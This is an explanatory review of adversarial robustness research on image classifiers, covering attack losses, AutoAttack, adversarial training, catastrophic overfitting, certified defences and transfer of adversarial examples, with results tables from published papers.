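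PGD can fail when a network is very confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero. This happened with the three-pixel classifier when its weights were multiplied by 100. Croce and Hein demonstrated the same problem on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, made the attack far more effective.

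A margin loss avoids the softmax and compares the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner's version is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Croce and Hein go further and divide the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit, which they call the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Multiplying all the logits by a constant then has no effect, as these values for a correctly classified image with three classes show:

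| Logits (correct class first) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 4 | 0.051 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 1,000, 700, 400 | 0 after rounding | −300 | −0.5 |

Across 43 networks trained to resist max-norm attacks, the best setting of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the DLR loss. APGD lowered these averages to 54.0% and 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore reduced average accuracy more than controlling the step size did.

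Gradient masking still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data that assigned a probability of exactly 1 to one of two classes. On another network, APGD's success did not rise steadily with ε, which is a warning sign of masking. The paper traced the masking to the limits of floating-point arithmetic and overcame it with a modified DLR loss, since the standard version needs a third logit, which a two-class network doesn't have.

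### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. The first component runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and the second runs it on a targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation instead of the highest loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and uses the network's scores to decide which to keep, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it.

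Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. In 48 cases the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

The following table shows five of these networks. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image make the output change abruptly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes it as intentionally designed to mask gradients. Pang and colleagues published the last defence in 2020.

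| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
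| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

No single attack is reliable on all five. FAB fooled the k-winners-take-all network on no additional images, whereas Square Attack, which does not use gradients, cut its accuracy to a quarter.

These results also test the first-order conjecture, which holds up well for Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04%, 3 points below the earlier figure that Croce and Hein cite but less than 2 points below the 45.8% in the 2017 paper. Gradient attacks had improved for three years but found little that PGD missed, and the attack without gradients did worse than the others.

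Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest of the four attacks on the MNIST network. This is not a counterexample to the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients. But Mądry and colleagues had also expected robustness against PGD to protect a network from all the attacks then known, and had thought attackers without gradients were weaker than those with them. On MNIST they were wrong about which was weaker, though the loss of accuracy was small.

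Pang and colleagues' network is a counterexample to the general version of the conjecture. Its accuracy was 89.5% against a strengthened PGD using the cross-entropy loss, but 0% when the same algorithm used a different loss. Both attacks use only gradients. Resisting PGD is therefore good evidence of resistance to other gradient attacks only if the network's gradients are informative and the evaluator has chosen a suitable loss.

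### Adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to how each new defence works. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them with techniques that were already well known. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, which had been rare in 2017, but the evaluators had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

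The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and most of the work went into choosing the loss. Tramèr and colleagues want a loss to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always means a better attack. Suppose a defence uses a detector to reject suspicious images before classifying the rest. An attack that maximises only the classifier's error may produce images that the detector rejects, and further optimisation will not fix this. One solution is to pick an ordinary photograph from another class and alter the input until the network's internal features match the photograph's. The detector then has little to distinguish the two.

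### Evaluating defences in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual starting point. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 validation images per network and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks.

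Even well-established methods can give misleading results. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, calls the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weightings. It also cites evidence that faulty gradients have inflated estimates of the robustness of diffusion purification.

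Careful evaluation can also suggest that a defence does not rely on masking gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA, as one would expect if it masks gradients. Another, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under any of the attacks, and those using its true gradients were usually the strongest or nearly so. At a budget of 16/255, BPDA was sometimes stronger, so this defence may mask gradients to some extent at large budgets.

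*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could write attacks on published defences when given the papers and code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified exercises but only 13% of 51 real implementations, where the best agent succeeded on 21%. These results date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The paper also reports that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

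Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position*, presented at ICML in 2026, that robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations is still largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. But they consider this an easy case compared with attacks on language models. For an image classifier, the evaluator mainly has to ensure that the input gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples.

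## Training networks on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, an attack generates adversarial examples against a network's current weights, and training adjusts the weights so that the network labels those examples correctly. To generate the examples, Szegedy's group used L-BFGS in 2013, Goodfellow's group used FGSM in 2014, and Mądry's group used PGD in 2017.

### From a pool of examples to a mixed loss

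Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing a random part of the pool with new examples. The network, which had two hidden layers of 100 units, reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of that size has an error of 1.6% with a weight penalty alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

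The improvement came only when the outputs of each layer were also altered and used to train the layers above. Adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than altered digits. The reported gain is in error on unaltered digits, so it doesn't show that the network became harder to fool.

With the faster FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of two losses:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

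"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set the loss weight α to 0.5, so the loss on each clean digit and the loss on its FGSM copy counted equally. Each update used the network's current weights to generate the FGSM copies, so the adversarial examples changed as the network trained.

With this loss, the test error of a maxout network trained with dropout fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They also changed the rule for ending training, because the error on clean validation digits had leveled off while the error on adversarial ones was still changing. Five runs with the new rule averaged a test error of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. The best earlier result was 0.79%, which is about one more misclassified digit in the test set of 10,000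 than the new average.

The network also became harder to fool. Its error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size had left it between 86% and 90%. Its average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the method to searching among noisy copies of a digit for the few that are hard for the network to classify. But they tested it only with one-step attacks, and later experiments with PGD give reason to doubt the 17.9% figure.

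### The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

For logistic regression, no search is necessary, because a formula gives the loss on the worst possible perturbation. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the probability of the positive class be 1/(1 + e^(−score)), with score w·x + b. The loss on a clean image is then

softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

An attacker who adds δ changes the argument of the softplus by −y(w·δ). Softplus rises with its argument, so by the earlier argument for linear scores the best choice is δ = −yε·sign(w). The gain is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which mathematicians write as ε‖w‖₁. The gain is the same for both classes. The worst-case loss is therefore

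softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues printed the formula as softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), with y multiplying the whole bracket. This matches the correct formula for y = 1. For y = −1, it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ where it should add it, so the perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it.

The three-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM has weights (2, −1, 0.5), so ‖w‖₁ is 3.5 and a budget of 0.1 gives ε‖w‖₁ = 0.35. The classifier correctly labels a negative image with a score of −0.25, and its loss on that image is 0.58. The correct formula gives a worst-case loss of softplus(0.10) = 0.74. The printed formula gives softplus(−0.60) = 0.44, which is lower than the loss on the clean image.

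The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. An ℓ1 penalty applies however well the classifier does, but in adversarial training the term is inside the softplus, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident. If ε‖w‖₁ is 0.35 and the score of a positive image is 10, the worst-case loss is softplus(0.35 − 10), or about 0.00006, and training barely shrinks the weights further. If the classifier can't fit the data, the term makes the fit worse.

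Goodfellow and colleagues tried both an ℓ1 penalty and adversarial training on a maxout network. An ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training digits, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

Adversarial training has limited benefit for a linear classifier, because the classifier can't keep its output constant around every training image and still give different images different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can represent a function that does both if it has enough units, but training may not find it.

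### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The average runs over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began publishing on it in 1939. For logistic regression, the inner maximum (the worst-case loss) has an exact solution.

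For a deep network, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each update of the weights works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a short way against that gradient.
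5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on altered images, whereas the 2014 method also uses the originals. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD for the same batch, because training passes over the data many times and each image gets a new random start on each pass. With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

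The formula specifies what a defence should achieve against every attack within the budget. If the inner maximum for an image is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed on it, but PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

Two earlier papers had used a similar formula with one-step attacks. According to Mądry and colleagues, one of them reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so that figure can't have measured real robustness.

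### What Danskin's theorem allows

Step 3 above treats the perturbation as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Write φ(θ) for the inner maximum on one image and δ* for the perturbation that attains it. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Under Danskin's conditions, when the weights change very slightly, the resulting change in the worst perturbation has no effect on the maximum loss. Training can therefore run the attack, hold the resulting perturbation fixed and compute an ordinary gradient there, without differentiating through the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had worried about this in 2014 because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the gradient in their training couldn't account for how FGSM's perturbation would change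 with the weights.

The theorem requires that:

- the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded;
- the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights that varies continuously;
- δ* is a true maximum over the whole budget;
- no other perturbation attains the same maximum.

These networks clearly meet only the condition on the set of perturbations. Their gradients can jump, because ReLU units have a kink at zero and max-pooling has one wherever two inputs tie. Mądry and colleagues reply that the points where the gradient jumps have measure zero and that training will never land on one.

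PGD also finds local maxima, not the true maximum. A local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the training step reduces the loss that an attacker confined to that region can cause, but the loss elsewhere in the budget may stay the same or rise. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a more general version of the theorem covers functions with kinks but still requires at least one truly optimal perturbation. It also gives a case where using the wrong perturbation gives an update of zero, so training stops. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and defends the method by its results.

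A different problem arises when δ* is not unique. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that a small step against the gradient at any exact maximum lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample showing that such a step may instead raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

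A network with two weights, a and b, shows how. Suppose that two perturbations are equally bad when both weights are zero, and that the losses near that point are

loss under perturbation P = 1 + 2a + b

loss under perturbation Q = 1 − a + b

The attack happens to return P. The gradient of the loss under P is (2, 1), so a step of 0.1 against it sets a to −0.2 and b to −0.1. The loss under P falls to 0.5, but the loss under Q rises to 1.1, and so does the worst-case loss. A smaller step has the same effects to a lesser degree. Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

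The proof of the corollary shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concludes that a step in the opposite direction lowers it. This conclusion can fail at a kink, where two maxima tie and the worst-case loss can rise in both directions. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but a step of ordinary size can also raise the worst-case loss when two maxima are nearly equal, and PGD finds many maxima of nearly equal height.

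Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients at several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains the reason: making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example need not make it less sensitive to the others for the same image. On CIFAR-10, this made networks robust faster in early training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still works better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using batch statistics. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. The best argument for PGD training is therefore empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily.

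### Why one-step training can fail

Mądry and colleagues trained their standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks against FGSM and against seven-step PGD. The table gives their accuracy at ε = 8/255:

| Network | Trained against | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
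| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained wide network classifies 95.1% of the FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images. It is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones because it has learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, an effect called label leaking. When FGSM starts from a random point, accuracy is nearly the same, at 95.0%.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure of FGSM training to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can memorise without becoming robust to other examples nearby. They found FGSM adequate when the allowed perturbation is small, because the loss is often nearly linear over short distances, and FGSM then produces examples similar to PGD's.

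### Results and the role of capacity

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made by PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 6.4% for the ordinary network. Under their hardest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, its accuracy was 89.3%.

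On CIFAR-10, the wide PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. With ordinary training it classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, so PGD training lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

They also found that robust classification needs a larger network. A simple boundary that separates the training images may still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, so separating the boxes requires a more complicated boundary. They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network that began with two filters in its first layer and four in its second. The smallest networks could learn the digits from clean images, but under PGD training they gave every digit the same label. As the networks grew, the loss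 on adversarial examples fell. On CIFAR-10, the wide network beat the standard one by 7.9 points on clean images and 2.1 points on images attacked with PGD.

### What the MNIST network learned

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect. Its first layer has 32 filters, but the PGD-trained version uses only three, and each of the three has a single nonzero weight. A filter of this kind looks at one pixel at a time and computes

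max(0, αx − β)

which is zero for every pixel darker than a threshold. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5. A black pixel, at 0, can rise to at most 0.3 under the attack, so the filter still returns zero and the attacker's change disappears. Most pixels in a digit are black, so this removes most of the attack before the second layer sees it. The network also learned strongly uneven biases in its output layer. Mądry and colleagues suggest that it had become more cautious about predicting classes that are easy to attack.

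They tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image, so the thresholds are not enough by themselves. The thresholds may still explain why MNIST was so much easier than CIFAR-10, because digits are nearly black and white, which lets a network put a threshold in the gap between dark and light, while photographs have no comparable gap.

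Thresholds may also have made the network seem more robust in tests than it was. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, which provides no information to gradient-based attacks. That may be why Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective part of AutoAttack against this network.

Both PGD-trained networks were at least as accurate against attacks with smaller budgets as they were at the training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed its training value of 0.3, so training against one budget doesn't guarantee robustness to a larger one. A fixed threshold would produce such a drop, because it keeps a black pixel black until the attacker can raise the pixel's value above the threshold.

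### Catastrophic overfitting and its repairs

PGD training became the standard method, but it requires so much computation that many researchers returned to one-step attacks. The main problem with training on one-step attacks is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with FGSM suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reported that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass over the data.

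According to *SORA*, Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse. Their small network has a robust accuracy of 43.2% under AutoAttack, close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger one. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes several later methods. N-FGSM draws the random start from a range wider than the budget. FGSM-PGI starts from gradient information saved earlier in training. FreeAT uses each batch several times in a row and reuses the gradients. In Pan's view, each repair worked for a while before the failure returned in another form.

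Researchers disagree about the cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observed that a few "abnormal" training examples appear before the collapse, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it as intended. Penalising such examples during training prevented the collapse with little extra computation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that a network learns to associate with a label. On this account, the network overfits to the perturbation, which acts as a trigger, similar to the label leaking of 2017.

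Pan instead studied how the weights move during training. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and every 100 batches he saved the weights and their running average over recent updates. Robust accuracy collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed in a useful direction. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

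Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed values. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. Weak attacks would not have revealed the problem either, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

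His repair monitors accuracy under PGD on held-out images and resets the weights to their average whenever that accuracy drops too far. He combined it with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in half of its runs without the resets and in none with them. With the resets, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs. On CIFAR-100, it slightly beat a multi-step method with about half the computation.

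The resets failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually follows the weights. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. If so, something pushes the weights in a consistent direction, perhaps the shortcut that the backdoor account describes.

The collapse also depends on whether the network is pretrained. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a network trained from scratch with FGSM at ε = 8/255 on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, ended with near-zero accuracy under PGD. When training started from a pretrained network and adjusted only a small share of its weights, FGSM training remained stable up to ε = 12/255, but at 16/255 it performed much worse than PGD training.

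### More data and larger networks

Most of the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017 has come with larger networks and more training images. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest known robust accuracy under AutoAttack or any other attack. The following table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 as of 2 April 2026. WideResNet is a family of convolutional networks, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width.

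| Network | Year | Additional training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
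| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The two 2020 networks come from the same paper and have the same architecture, so the extra photographs probably account for most of the 8.7-point difference. The 2023 network used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 one and did better, so the number of images is not all that matters. The title of the 2023 paper attributes the improvement to better diffusion models, which generated the images.

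Network size also affects robustness. In the 2021 paper, robust accuracy for three networks trained with 100 million synthetic images rose with size, from 58.5% for a ResNet-18 to 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, which fits the 2017 finding that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification.

The 73.7% network is the current leader and comes from a 2024 study of how robustness scales, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It trained with 6,000 times as many synthetic images as real ones, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but it ranks second because its accuracy fell to 73.1% when evaluators attacked it with APGD and BPDA.

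*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 disagreement about whether adversarial examples can be eliminated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, expected that no practical amount of computing power would remove them from networks trained by gradient descent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that classifying all perturbed images correctly takes more capacity and data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both. The RobustBench entries partly support Christiano, since larger networks trained on more data have become steadily more robust. But they don't show that the method will succeed completely. The leading network still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images under attacks with a single small perturbation budget, and 20 percentage points of that error are due to the attack.

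Robust accuracy is much lower on harder data. For CIFAR-100 at the same budget, the best entry on RobustBench on 3 April 2026 had 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses half the budget, 4/255. The 30 ImageNet networks covered in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published up to 2024, averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack.

Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy these networks lose by comparing each one with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of all the comparisons used only a similar architecture, but those on ImageNet all used the same one. For CIFAR-10 under a weaker attack, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the loss was only 3.5 points. The loss has fallen for the best networks. The ten most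 robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 93.7% on clean images, though the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

### Guarantees against every attack

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's label for a particular image. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have such a proof, is therefore a lower bound.

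RobustBench mostly lists networks tested by attack, but it includes a small five-layer network trained for provable robustness. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this network has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so it is known to within 0.4 points. The leading network has a far higher accuracy under attack, 73.7%, but RobustBench lists no comparable lower bound for it. Training for provable robustness left the small network with an accuracy of only 44.7% on clean images.

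One way to prove that a network is robust is to compute limits on what each layer can output for any allowed input. The Lipschitz bounds of 2013 did this, but for AlexNet they were far too loose to be useful. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier without analysing its layers. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

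Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label "cat" with probability p, which is more than one half. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of "cat" can't fall far. In the worst case it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This is more than one half as long as

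‖δ‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

so no perturbation shorter than that can change the label. The argument uses nothing about f except p, which is why it works for networks of any size.

With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a guaranteed radius of 0.64, and a p of 0.99 gives 1.16. No one can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the smoothed classifier estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. A larger radius requires more samples or more noise. The guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong, which comes from the sampling and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

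The noise limits what the method can achieve. At σ = 0.5, it hides much of a photograph, so f needs training on noisy images or a denoiser in front of it, such as a diffusion model. The radius is also a Euclidean distance, so for a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers every perturbation only up to a max norm of 1.16/√3,072, or about five brightness levels, which is less than the customary eight. Finally, the proof covers the smoothed classifier and not f itself, and it guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

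## How widely the weakness is shared across networks and kinds of input

The claim that almost every network has adversarial examples is often confused with the separate claim that one network's adversarial examples fool other networks. The first could be true without the second if each network's adversarial examples were harmless to all the others. An attacker would then gain nothing by developing examples on a substitute network. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples close to the original image for every network and image they tried, and they also tested the examples made for one network on others.

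### Transfer between digit classifiers

They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned from one half. Network B learned from the same half but had layers of 123 and 456 units. Network C was A's twin in shape but learned only from the other half. Each got about 2% of the clean test digits wrong. Szegedy and colleagues then altered the test digits by the smallest amount their search could find, until one network misclassified all of them, and gave the altered digits to the other two:

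| Test digits | Distortion (RMS) | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
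| Altered to fool C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred only weakly. The digits that fooled A every time fooled its twin C only 5.9% of the time, 3.5 percentage points more than random noise did. When Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each change but enlarged it to a distortion of 0.1, C's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise. They describe the enlargement as 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of two thirds. The smallest successful change ends just past the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out.

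Enlarged perturbations transferred better between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared an architecture. Adversarial examples made for network A also fooled network B, which had a different architecture but was trained on the same digits, 98% of the time.

A similar test on six MNIST models, including linear ones, gave mixed results. Digits altered to fool the network with 200 units per layer caused 20.3% error in the one with 100, but digits altered to fool the 100-unit network caused only 6.6% error in the 200-unit one. Some of the high error rates don't reflect transfer. The linear model with the strongest weight penalty misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered for the 100-unit network and 21.2% of the same digits unaltered.

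### Agreement on the wrong label

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that models fooled by the same image often give it the same wrong label. Accidents in the training of one network would not explain this agreement. The researchers generated adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on a linear model, softmax regression, and a nonlinear RBF network.

Of the digits that the maxout network got wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong label to 54.6% and the RBF network to 16.0%. These figures partly reflect how often each model was fooled at all. Counting only the digits that each model also got wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

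Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different parts of the data, so the same perturbations work against all the networks that resemble it. They conceded that this doesn't account for every shared mistake.

Two models that chose among the nine wrong labels at random would agree 11% of the time, so both figures are high. But random choice is a lenient comparison, because almost any classifier is more likely to label a distorted 4 as a 9 than as a 0, and that alone would produce some agreement. The experiment did not measure how often the same models agree on their ordinary mistakes.

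### Transfer between classifiers of photographs

The perturbations in PGD attacks are usually much larger than the minimum, and they transfer much better. Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples at 8/255 on one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another that they had trained separately from a different random start. The table gives the accuracy of the network under attack, for the standard and wide architectures:

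| Network under attack | Clean | Made on ordinary, standard | Made on ordinary, wide | Made on PGD-trained, standard | Made on PGD-trained, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.7% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary, wide | 95.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| PGD-trained, standard | 79.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 65.2% |
| PGD-trained, wide | 87.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 72.1% | 64.2% |

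Between ordinarily trained networks, the transfer attack lowered accuracy almost as much as a white-box attack did, and more than white-box FGSM. FGSM examples transferred less well, leaving accuracies between 21% and 35%.

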